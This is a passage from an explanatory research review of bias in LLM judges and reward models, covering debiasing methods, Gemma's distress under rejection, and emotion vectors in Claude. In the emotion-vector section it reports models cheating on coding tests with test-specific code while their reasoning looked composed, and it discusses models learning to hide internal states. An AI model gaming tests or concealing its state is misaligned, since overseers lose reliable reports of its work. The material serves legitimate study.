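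Suppose a judge compares a pair of answers and writes eight verdicts in the right format, two of which pick the better answer. If a correct pick is worth one point, the two correct verdicts get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. A misleading feature can make an easy pair useful again by causing some of the verdicts to be wrong.

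Reward models write no verdicts, so Zhou and colleagues train them with a *contrastive loss*. The model scores the preferred answer (s⁺), the original rejected answer and the rewritten one (s⁻₁ and s⁻₂). In its standard form the loss is

L = −log[exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s⁻₁) + exp(s⁻₂))].

Suppose the preferred answer scores 2, the original rejected answer scores 0, and a confident rewrite of that rejected answer scores 1.5. The loss is about 0.55. If the rewrite's score falls to 0, the loss falls to 0.24, so training pushes the model to give the confident wording less credit.

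### What bias-aware training achieved

The table compares training on ordinary pairs with bias-aware training. BSR is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong once the cue is added. The last four columns give agreement with the reference labels on general tests of judging.

| Judge and training | Right before cue (%) | Right with cue (%) | BSR (%) | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
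|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge model, Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | | | | |
| Untrained | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 | 37.1 | 68.3 | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Ordinary pairs | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 53.4 | 80.4 | 61.8 | 61.6 |
| Bias-aware | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 49.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 60.7 |
| **Reward model, Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | | | | |
| Ordinary pairs | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 | 60.9 | 89.9 | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Bias-aware | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 58.3 | 90.6 | 71.3 | 71.6 |
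| **Reward model, Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | | | | |
| Ordinary pairs | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 | 60.6 | 89.4 | 67.3 | 72.1 |
| Bias-aware | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 | 56.6 | 89.9 | 70.1 | 73.0 |

Bias-aware training cut the judge model's BSR by about half and the reward models' by more. It also lowered the judge model's scores on tests of general ability, mostly JudgeBench (3.7 points) and RM-Bench (2.5 points). The reward models lost 2.6 and 4.0 points on JudgeBench but gained slightly on the other three tests.

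Most of the improvement came from the rewritten answers. The reward models trained on ordinary pairs used a *hinge loss*, which requires only that the preferred answer score higher than the rejected one by a margin. With the same loss, adding the rewritten answers cut the Qwen reward model's BSR from 33.3% to 14.4% and raised its JudgeBench score from 60.9 to 63.1. Switching to the contrastive loss lowered the BSR by only another 2.2 points, and the JudgeBench score fell to 58.3. The simpler hinge loss may therefore suit a developer who cares about general judging better.

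Only a small share of the training pairs needs to be rewritten. Zhou and colleagues got the judge model's lowest BSR with one rewritten pair for every four ordinary ones. With equal numbers, the BSR was slightly higher, at 11.9%, and agreement on RMB fell from 60.7 to 53.2.

These results may overstate how fair the judges became. After bias-aware training, all three were 5.0 to 6.5 points more accurate with the misleading cue than without it, whereas all 18 judges in the original benchmark became less accurate when the cue was added. A judge that ignored the cue should do about equally well either way, so the trained judges probably learned to treat it as a sign of a bad answer. This habit improves accuracy in both training and testing because the cue always favours the worse answer. As with the tests of self-critique, making the cue favour the better answer equally often would remove the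 incentive.

Zhou and colleagues report the trained judges' results only as averages over all the biases, so a large improvement on one bias could hide a failure on another. They also did not test the judges on a type of bias left out of training. The results therefore show that a developer can train against a bias known in advance, but not that a judge trained to resist confident wording and citations will also resist, say, a flattering tone. Researchers could test this by training on six of the seven rewritten features and testing on the seventh.

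### Genii: models that train one another

Training on misleading pairs requires labels for the better answer. *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Genii, a method intended to reduce self-preference without human labels by using agreement within a group of models instead.

The models in the group take turns as the "client". The client i writes up to five answers to a question q, and each of the other models writes an answer of its own. A separate text encoder converts every answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar content have similar embeddings. The client's answer yₖ then gets a score for its average similarity to the others' answers:

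S(i, k) = average over j ≠ i of cos(Emb(yₖ), Emb(answer of model j)).

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Once every model has been the client, the method takes the highest-scoring answer as preferred (y⁺) and the lowest-scoring as rejected (y⁻). Each model V then trains on this pair by direct preference optimisation, with the loss

L = −log σ(β log[V(y⁺|q) / V₀(y⁺|q)] − β log[V(y⁻|q) / V₀(y⁻|q)]),

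where V₀ is a fixed reference version of the model and β controls how far training may move the model away from it. The loss falls as y⁺ becomes more likely relative to y⁻. The models practise writing answers, not judging them, so any improvement in their verdicts is an indirect effect.

Liu and colleagues measured *harmful self-preference*, which is how often a judge picks its own wrong answer over another model's correct one. The table gives the percentage on three sets of factual questions, before and after training.

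| Model | NQ | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group from three model families** | | | |
| Llama3.1-8B | 7.0 → 5.1 | 3.1 → 1.6 | 4.0 → 1.3 |
| Gemma2-9B | 32.4 → 28.9 | 40.6 → 34.4 | 46.4 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.5 → 52.1 | 62.9 → 50.4 | 70.1 → 49.2 |
| **Group from one model family** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.1 → 17.3 | 40.5 → 21.1 | 32.0 → 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.5 → 29.6 | 62.9 → 34.7 | 70.1 → 40.8 |
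| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2 → 38.1 | 45.5 → 39.0 | 21.4 → 31.1 |

In the group from three families, Gemma and Qwen also agreed more often with reference labels on all five tests of general judging. Llama did worse on two of the five, falling from 71.1% to 66.2% on one of them.

The drop in harmful self-preference is hard to interpret. The measure uses only questions that the judge got wrong, and it lacks the control that Roytburg and colleagues introduced, in which the judge also rates another model's wrong answer. Some of what it counts as self-preference is therefore probably confusion about the question. The test also uses answers that the models wrote before training. A trained model writes differently, so the "own" answers it rejects may no longer resemble what it now writes.

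The improvement may not have come from agreement either. When Liu and colleagues picked the preferred and rejected answers at random, Qwen2.5-7B's harmful self-preference on HotpotQA still fell from 62.9% to 50.9%, almost as far as with the real method. For Gemma, however, random pairs made harmful self-preference worse.

### A bias the whole group shares

Genii treats the answer closest to the group as the better one, so it can correct a bias found in only one model but cannot detect one that all the models share. Suppose two of three models answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the third correctly answers Canberra. If matching answers have a similarity of 1 and different ones 0.8, the Sydney answers each score 0.9 on average and the Canberra answer scores 0.8. The correct answer becomes y⁻, and all three models train to make it less likely. The same would happen to a plain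 answer in a group that favours padded ones.

Liu and colleagues did not test the effect of a shared bias. The bottom row of the table may show such an effect, since Qwen2.5-14B became more likely to defend its wrong TriviaQA answers after training with two smaller models from its own family. But the model improved on the other two question sets, so this is only weak evidence.

Using models from different companies makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out. In the experiment that Żatuchin reanalysed, models from several developers all preferred model-written text to human text. Combining those models' votes would not remove the preference, because they all share it.

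### Biases that persist in reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for biases in five reward models. Three were Skywork models, including the leader on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models. The other two were a model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one called DeBERTa. Fein and colleagues then tried to correct the biases by removing one direction from each model's activations.

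| Bias | What they found | Effect of a linear correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | DeBERTa favours long answers, while several newer models penalise them | Reduces the bias in both directions |
| Uncertainty | All five prefer a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one | Reduces the bias in all five |
| Position | All five favour some places in a list of options | Reduces the bias in three models |
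| Sycophancy | All five often prefer a user's wrong answer to the correct one | Reduces useful agreement too, or has other costs |
| Model style | Scores depend weakly on how typical a text is of particular language models | None expected to be enough, because style is mixed up with content |

The length test shows that efforts to prevent a bias can reverse it. For school maths problems, Fein and colleagues paired a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of either 171 or 477 words. DeBERTa did much better when the correct answer was long. Some newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, did worse when it was long because they sometimes preferred the shorter wrong answer.

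For the uncertainty test, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of an answer. When the correct answer had this opening, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training on such rewards would teach a language model to sound certain whether or not it is right.

The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it 24% to 63% of the time.

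### How a linear correction works

The correction relies on the way most reward models produce a score. The network turns a prompt and answer into a vector of activations, h, and a final layer called the *reward head* computes

r = w·h + b,

where w holds one weight for each activation and b is a constant. To find the direction for length, Fein and colleagues average h over long correct answers, subtract the average over short correct answers to the same questions, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction p. They then remove some or all of p from every new activation vector:

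h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component of h along p. For example, suppose h has two numbers, the first tracking length and the second tracking quality, with w = (2, 1) and b = 0. A long answer with h = (3, 4) scores 10, and a short answer of the same quality with h = (1, 4) scores 6. Removing the length direction p = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4) for both, so both score 4.

With a linear reward head, changing the weights has exactly the same effect, because

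w·h′ = (w − α(w·p)p)·h.

In the example, the edited weights are (0, 1), which also give both answers a score of 4. A developer can therefore make the correction once, in the reward head, without changing the rest of the model.

Removing a direction works only if it contains little that the model needs. This is less true of agreement with the user than of length, because a good reward model should favour agreement when the user suggests the right answer but not when the user suggests a wrong one. Fein and colleagues found that removing a single direction for agreement weakens both behaviours.

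The effect on general performance was small. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when they combined the length, position and uncertainty corrections. They count a drop of up to 5 points as no worse than the original. That margin is generous, since about 5 points separate the benchmark's top five models, but the measured loss was only 0.8 points.

The best strength for removing the confidence directions depends on the model. Fein and colleagues had the reward models choose "low", "medium" or "high" as the confidence statement for an answer, and measured how well the choice correlated with whether the model ranked the correct answer highest. For one Skywork model, removing the directions completely raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, because the confidence statements had carried useful information. Removing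 the directions at half strength left the second model's correlation at 0.35.

The length correction also helped when a reward model picked the best of 64 answers to the same question. On maths problems, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007 in absolute size. The accuracy of the chosen answers rose only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

### Choosing which edits to make

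Fein and colleagues decide in advance which bias to remove. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, prepare edits for several attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and then choose among them for each new dataset. A small encoder learns to produce one number, zₐ, that tracks each attribute a. The direction of the edit, Cₐ, is the covariance between zₐ and the activations, which shows how the activations tend to change as the attribute increases. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the new weights are

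wₐ = w − λ[(w·Cₐ) / (Cₐ·Cₐ)]Cₐ.

This is the same kind of edit as before, with a different direction. It multiplies the head's dependence on that direction by (1 − λ), so λ = 1 removes the dependence, and a larger λ would turn a preference for the attribute into a penalty. BiasReducer picks the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a set amount.

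For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes twice, by how strongly the scores vary with each attribute and by how much each edit would change the scores, then adds the two ranks. This needs no labels, and 100 examples led to the same choice as the full dataset in 89% of trials. But the ranking measures how much an attribute influences the scores, not whether it is irrelevant to quality. If longer answers really are better on some dataset, a good reward model's scores will vary with length there, and the method may remove a correct preference.

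Across five reward models, combining several edits raised average accuracy from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench and from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench. A standard retraining method reached 71.6% and 56.8%, though it beat the edits on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models. The edits produced their largest gain, from 32.8% to 50.8%, on pairs where style and human preference conflict. Guessing would score 50%, so the edits removed most of the models' bias towards the wrong answer on these pairs but left them with little ability to pick the right one.

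BiasReducer also affected models trained on the edited rewards. When Qwen3-4B was trained with an unedited reward model, its average answer grew from 274 to 331 words. With the edited version, the average was 285 words. Claude Sonnet 5, as judge, also rated the answers from the model trained with the edited version higher for quality (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10) and lower for sycophancy (0.04 against 0.08). The lower sycophancy score is compatible with the finding that sycophancy resists linear correction, because the two tests measured different things. Claude rated how sycophantic the answers were, and they scored low even without the edit, whereas Fein and colleagues tested whether a reward model could agree with users who were right and disagree with users who were wrong.

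### Finding an unknown bias and retraining against it

Both kinds of edit start from a list of attributes that somebody wrote. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to look for biases without such a list. This *explainer* reads two answers that a reward model has scored and suggests what made one score higher, such as more formal language.

A counterfactual test then checks each suggestion in both directions. Another model adds the suggested behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. Suggestions that pass both checks become preferred examples for training the explainer, and an equal number of others become rejected examples. On one reward model, 48% of the trained explainer's suggestions passed both checks, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. The trained explainer's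 other suggestions were wrong, or at least unconfirmed, so its suggestions need the test before anyone acts on them.

The method used 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B to identify six suspicious patterns in its scores. One was a preference for polished language, such as "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" over "You can expect around 70% accuracy". Another was a preference for precise statements of uncertainty, such as "with roughly 80–90% confidence". Fein and colleagues had found that reward models penalise vague admissions of doubt, so a reward model's scores may depend more on how uncertainty is expressed than on whether it is justified.

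To retrain the reward model, He and colleagues had GPT-4o add one of these habits to the rejected answer in human preference pairs, much as in bias-aware training. They then fine-tuned the model to keep preferring the other answer. They also fine-tuned a control version on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
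| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | None | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | Ordinary data | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | Targeted data | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | Ordinary data | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | Targeted data | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | None | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| | Ordinary data | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | Targeted data | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

RewardHackBench tests whether a reward model is misled by answers that exploit its weaknesses. On this test, ordinary data accounts for 6.0 points of RM-Mistral's 8.5-point improvement. On JudgeBiasBench it accounts for only about 1 point of 5.5, so the targeted pairs clearly matter there. The Skywork model, initially the strongest, gained little, and its accuracy on RewardHackBench's sycophancy items fell from 79.5% to 77.1%.

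This method has the same weakness as bias-aware training, because the habit appears only in rejected answers. It also relies on a model to judge which habits are irrelevant. For example, a stated confidence of 80–90% is useful if the evidence supports it and padding if the writer made it up, but a reward model trained on these pairs might learn to penalise it in both cases.

### Steering and concept editing in judge models

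A judge model that writes its verdicts has no reward head to edit, but researchers can *steer* it by finding a direction in its activations associated with some behaviour, then adding or subtracting that direction as the model runs. Tsui used steering to make two small models correct more of their own errors.

*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) used steering to reduce self-preference in judges. The study separated cases where a judge wrongly chose its own answer from cases where its own answer was better. Steering removed up to 97% of the wrong choices, more than prompting or preference optimisation did. However, the steered judges became unreliable when their own answer was better. The steering direction evidently affected more than the bias, much as the agreement direction did in reward models.

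In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied a related method to hiring decisions. They asked models whether to interview candidates and added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%. With these details, instructions to avoid bias stopped working reliably. Interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

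They then found directions in the activations that tracked race and gender, and set every candidate to the same neutral value along each. If p is such a direction and c the neutral value, the edit is

h′ = h − (p·h)p + cp.

The remaining difference was usually below 1% and always below 2.5%, with little loss of general performance. The directions came from a simple synthetic dataset but also worked in the realistic settings. Race and gender suit this edit because a hiring decision should not depend on them at all, so the model loses nothing it needs for that decision. The edit requires access to the model's activations, which outside developers do not have for closed commercial models. It could also cause mistakes if the same model had a legitimate use for the information, such as choosing pronouns in a letter to the candidate.

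## Does training change the appraisal or only what the model says?

Training can stop a model from expressing a distorted judgement without changing whatever produced it. The best-documented attempt to distinguish a change in expression from a change in the underlying cause involves Gemma, a family of open models from Google. When users rejected its answers, Gemma often responded with self-criticism and despair disproportionate to the failure. A short round of training almost eliminated these reactions, and the researchers then examined the model's activations to see what had changed besides its responses.

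Psychologists draw a similar distinction in people. Gross and John (2003) define *cognitive reappraisal* as construing a situation in a way that changes its emotional impact. An applicant might treat an admissions interview as a chance to find out whether she likes the school rather than as a test of her worth. *Expressive suppression* means holding back the outward signs of an emotion, as when a card player with a great hand keeps a straight face. *Antecedent- and Response-Focused Emotion Regulation* (Gross, 1998) compares the two in an experiment where 120 people watched a disgusting film. Gross told some to think about the film in a way that would make them feel nothing, and others to behave so that an observer wouldn't know they felt anything. IEEE's *Emotion regulation*, an overview of the research, reports that reappraisal lowers both the felt emotion and its expression, while suppression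 lowers only the expression.

Researchers can use this distinction without assuming that a language model feels anything, by comparing what the model writes with its activations and later behaviour. Reappraisal acts before the emotional response has fully developed, so despite its name it is closer to prevention than to revision.

### How Gemma reacted to rejection

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tested nine models from seven families, collecting 4,000 responses from each. Most of the tasks were impossible number puzzles. In one, the model had to reach 156 from the numbers 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150, and was falsely told that a solution existed. The other tasks were ordinary requests and questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" The user rejected every answer with a message like "No, that's not right. Try again." Conversations lasted three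 to eight turns, and in some the user was aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic.

Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the most negative passage in each response and rated it from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (complete breakdown). A mild apology for repeated failure scored 1 or 2, and making many attempts did not count as frustration. Scores of 5 or more counted as high. An independent check was important because two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Google, and one of the models being judged was another Claude model. GPT-5-mini rescored 260 responses, and its ratings were within one point of the originals for 78% of them.

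In the eight-turn conversations, over 70% of the largest Gemma model's responses scored high, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. In a response that scored 6, it wrote, "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem", and at 10 it produced broken sentences and rows of crying emojis. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, also from Google, criticised themselves with words like "unacceptable" and "inexcusable" but stayed coherent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely went beyond "ugh". Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the comparison doesn't describe current ones.

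Three further experiments narrowed down the cause:

- When the user wrote "Continue" or "Okay" in place of a rejection, Gemma's average stayed flat at about 1.7 on the impossible puzzles. Being stuck was therefore not enough to cause the reaction.
- When the researchers kept the rejections but hid Gemma's earlier replies from it, about 14% of responses scored 5 or more by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% in the full conversation. Gemma's own distressed text evidently fed the next response.
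- When they put the whole history into a single user message, 77% of responses still had high scores by the eighth turn.

Moving the text out of Gemma's own turns did not calm the model, which contrasts with the findings on self-attribution bias and the self-correction blind spot.

The frustration scale measures language, so it only indirectly measures how Gemma evaluated its work. A model could calmly and wrongly conclude that its answer was worthless and still score 0. Recognising that a puzzle is impossible also does not improve the score. Gemma's reaction looks most like a distortion on questions such as the one about France, where its answer was right and the rejection gave no good reason to doubt it. On the puzzles, Gemma had failed, and only the severity of its reaction was unwarranted.

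### Where the reaction came from

To find out which stage of training was responsible, Soligo and colleagues compared Gemma, Qwen and OLMo before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a *base model* into an assistant.

Base models don't reliably hold conversations, so the researchers gave every model the beginning of a response and measured how it continued. They took 20 distressed responses by Gemma, cut them off either near the start or where the first emotional words appeared, and had Claude paraphrase them to disguise Gemma's style. Each model wrote 50 continuations of each opening.

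The three base models behaved similarly, although OLMo's had the most high-scoring continuations on ordinary questions cut off at the first emotional words (14%, against 8% for Gemma and 5% for Qwen). Post-training made high-scoring continuations less common in OLMo and Qwen and more common in Gemma. When the models continued neutral openings to the number puzzles, 6% of the post-trained Gemma's continuations had high scores, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

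The last comparison used only ten openings, all originally from Gemma, but the difference was in the same direction in every setting. The researchers had no access to Google's training data or to intermediate versions of the model, so they could not identify which part of post-training was responsible.

### Training on pairs of calm and distressed answers

Reassurance in the prompt helped but was not enough. The researchers told Gemma that it was "naturally calm and centered" and added encouragement to each rejection. Its average score in three-turn conversations fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses still scored 5 or more.

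They then used the calmest of these responses, with the reassurance removed from the prompts, as training data. They paired 280 distressed answers with calm answers to the same puzzles at the same turn, and trained Gemma on the pairs by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the method that Genii used on its groups of models. For a conversation x, a calm answer y⁺ and a distressed answer y⁻, the loss is

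L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]).

Here π is the model being trained, π₀ is the fixed original, and β was 0.1.

The two models are identical at the start, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training makes the calm answer 150 times more likely and the distressed one 150 times less likely, each logarithm changes by about 5, the bracket comes to 10, and the loss falls to about 0.31. For a calm answer of 500 tokens, a 150-fold increase means each token becomes only about 1% more likely.

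Most of the distressed answers in the pairs were mild. About two thirds scored only 3, and fewer than 3% scored 7 or more. Some of the calm answers also contained traces of distress. In one that the judge rated 0, Gemma tells the user, "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase."

One pass of training on these pairs cut the average share of high-scoring responses from 35% to 0.3%. All the pairs came from number puzzles, but the improvement carried over to ordinary questions, hostile users and longer conversations. In a separate test, another model tried for up to 20 turns to provoke anger, fear, depression or frustration, and the trained Gemma reacted about as much as Llama-70B and Qwen-32B. Its scores on tests of mathematics, science, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall, which is some evidence that it had not simply learned to give up on hard problems.

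### Why calm examples alone failed

Soligo and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which Gemma learned to imitate calm answers without seeing distressed ones. They mixed 650 calm answers with 500 ordinary training examples. The frustration scores did not fall, and a second version, with answers in the style of an enthusiastic teacher, raised them slightly.

The researchers' explanation is that fine-tuning made Gemma wordier. The table shows its answers to puzzles where the user's tone varied. The last column gives the share of each answer that consisted of words rather than numbers or symbols.

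| Version of Gemma | Average length | Share made up of words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 447 | 49.2% |
| Fine-tuned on calm answers | 836 | 58.9% |
| Fine-tuned on teacher-style answers | 1,074 | 68.5% |
| DPO | 433 | 50.3% |

More prose gives a model more room for emotional remarks. The scoring method strengthens this effect because the judge rates only the most negative passage, and a longer answer has more passages to choose from. But length can't be the whole explanation. The calm training answers were shorter than Gemma's usual ones, though they contained a higher proportion of words, so imitating them should not have doubled the length.

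The loss functions suggest another reason. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the calm answers but doesn't directly change the probability of the distressed ones, whereas DPO trains on the difference between them. Both answers in a pair contain apologies, arithmetic and promises to start again, so these largely cancel out and leave mostly the emotional language. Soligo and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two methods also differed in their data and training settings.

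### Prevention without recovery

The DPO model seldom produced distressed responses, but it was much less reliable at recovering from one already under way. To test recovery, the researchers took distressed responses that scored 7 or more, cut off the last 200 tokens, paraphrased the rest and had each model continue from there. None of the models recovered consistently. The DPO model still scored 5 or more in 38% of its continuations, which was better than the original Gemma but only about as good as its base model.

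The training data explain why. The judge scored each answer by its most negative passage, so an answer that began in despair and ended calmly could not have received the score of 0 or 1 required of a preferred answer. Gemma was therefore trained on 280 examples of staying calm and none of becoming calm again. The training pairs in *Constitutional AI* had the same gap.

The recovery test is harsh because the trained model would rarely write such passages itself, and a model that has learned to continue text can be expected to continue a breakdown in the same style. But models sometimes have to work from text they would not have written, as when an agent takes over a task from another model. The obvious next experiment is to train a model on pairs that share a distressed opening and differ only in whether the answer recovers. Comparing that model with the existing one would show whether this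 kind of training can teach recovery or only prevent breakdowns.

### Did anything change inside Gemma?

If training had only taught Gemma to avoid certain words, changing only its last layers, close to where it produces each word, might have been enough. To test this, Soligo and colleagues repeated the DPO training but changed only selected layers.

Training the last 20 layers did not reduce the distress effectively, while training the last 30 worked nearly as well as training all of them. A few middle layers were enough, since the average frustration score was below 1.1 on every test when changes were confined to layers 25 to 30 or 30 to 35. Changes to layers 40 to 50 had little effect. The training therefore seems to work by altering something that happens well before the model chooses its words.

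The second experiment measured emotion in the activations. The researchers sorted about 1,200 words from Gemma's vocabulary into six basic emotions, such as anger, sadness and joy. They took activations from the middle of the network and applied the step that normally turns the final activations into a score for every possible next word. High scores for "furious" and similar words counted as a sign of anger. They expressed each score in standard deviations from its average on ordinary conversations, and corrected for a tendency of all word scores to rise and fall together.

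Both versions of Gemma processed the same distressed conversation, so the text could not explain the difference between them. In the original model, anger averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn, and sadness later took its place. In the trained model, neither averaged more than 0.2. Across 12 conversations, negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations in the original model and about 0.5 in the trained one. In the original, they were already high before any emotional words appeared.

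Together these results are reasonable evidence that training changed more than Gemma's choice of words, as reappraisal would. But the second measure is built from emotion words, which weakens this evidence. Training made those words less likely, so their scores in the middle layers could fall even if some other internal response to failure remained. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions would be hard to detect, because researchers can check a measurement only against the emotional tone of text.

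### Emotion representations that affect behaviour

A measurement of an internal state is more convincing if changing the state also changes what the model does. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested for such effects in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They call the resulting direction in the activations an *emotion vector*.

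The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller, for example, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, although the rest of the message stayed the same.

Steering with the vectors changed the model's evaluative judgements. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with an equally rated one would win about 77% of them with "blissful" added and about 15% with "hostile". The activities themselves did not change, so this was a distortion that the experimenters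 caused from inside the network.

Steering also affected the model's behaviour. In one set of coding tasks, the model could not pass all the tests without cheating, for example by writing code that worked only on the test cases. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector to about 70% when they added it. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect.

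The two ways of increasing cheating affected the model's text differently. With less "calm", it wrote things like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." With more "desperate", its reasoning could read as composed and methodical while it cheated. **An emotion representation can therefore influence a model's behaviour without showing in its text.** The experimenters created this state artificially, so it doesn't show how often this happens in normal use. In an unsteered example, though, activation of the "desperate" vector rose as the tests kept failing and fell after the model passed them by cheating.

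These results don't show that Claude feels desperate, because the vectors also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters. They mostly track the emotion relevant to the text at that moment, with no sign of a lasting mood. Their activity just before a reply closely predicted the reply's emotional tone (a correlation of 0.87). This complicates the Gemma result, because lower emotion readings in the middle of a network could mean that the model is planning a calmer answer rather than evaluating the failure differently.

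The Gemma study measured wording, benchmark scores and activations, but not behaviour under pressure. Giving both versions of Gemma an impossible coding task after several rejections would help show whether training changed the appraisal or only its expression. If the trained version wrote calmly but cheated as often as the original, suppression would be the more likely explanation.

### Why a more capable model might only hide the state

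A model can learn to produce calm text by no longer generating the distressed response, or by still generating it internally and not showing it. Both lower the DPO loss, and a training signal that depends only on text can't distinguish between them. Soligo and colleagues suggest that Gemma may have been unable to hide the response, since a model that collapses into strings of emojis doesn't seem to have much control over what it reveals. A more capable model might have that control, and could then act on a state that doesn't show in its answers.

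Sofroniew and colleagues share the concern and add that a habit of concealment could spread into other kinds of dishonesty. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of that research for general readers, describes such masking as a form of learned deception. This remains a prediction, because neither study trained a model to hide an emotion and then observed these effects. It is plausible because Claude Sonnet 4.5 already has a representation for situations in which a character stays outwardly calm when anger would be expected.

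Calm wording is also weak evidence of which emotion representations are active. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never produced high-frustration responses in the Gemma study. Yet Sofroniew and colleagues found that its post-training increased the activity of vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" just before its replies, and reduced that of excitable ones such as "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". The two studies used different prompts, and the change may only reflect a more sober way of answering, but someone reading only the replies in the Gemma study would have had no reason to suspect it.

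Both groups would prefer to address the problem earlier in training, for instance by choosing pretraining text that shows people responding well to setbacks. Soligo and colleagues particularly warn against training distress out of a model's chain of thought, because that could remove a useful warning sign and leave its cause in place. Making a model calmer may also distort other judgements. Adding the "calm", "happy" or "loving" vector made Claude more likely to agree with users' unlikely claims, and subtracting any of these vectors made it harsher. With the "loving" vector added, Claude encouraged a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters, whereas without steering it had politely explained why coincidence was more likely.

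Developers could look for hidden states directly, but the first attempt was discouraging. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a character's emotion from the model's activations, using dialogues in which some characters concealed their feelings. It identified the hidden emotion 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing among the 15 options. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, so it had probably learned peculiarities of the staged dialogues.

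## Do models know what moved their judgements, and can they learn to say so?

People often can't tell what influenced their choices, even when they feel sure. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They gave reasons for their choices, but nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked about it directly.

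Nisbett and Wilson also had outside observers guess what influences people in such experiments. The observers did about as well as the participants, so the participants had probably also been guessing from common beliefs about why people choose things.

A judge model with a position bias could go wrong in the same way. It might write that it preferred an answer for its clarity, because judges usually give that kind of reason. *Introspection* means reporting on one's own states or processes by having access to them, rather than inferring them from general knowledge or observed behaviour. An accurate report does not prove introspection, since a guess can also be accurate.

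### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested language models by comparing them with outsiders. The researchers asked a model about its response to a prompt without letting it respond first or reason in writing. For example, they asked what the second letter of its answer would be if it had to continue a list of animals. They then ran the prompt separately to check the prediction.

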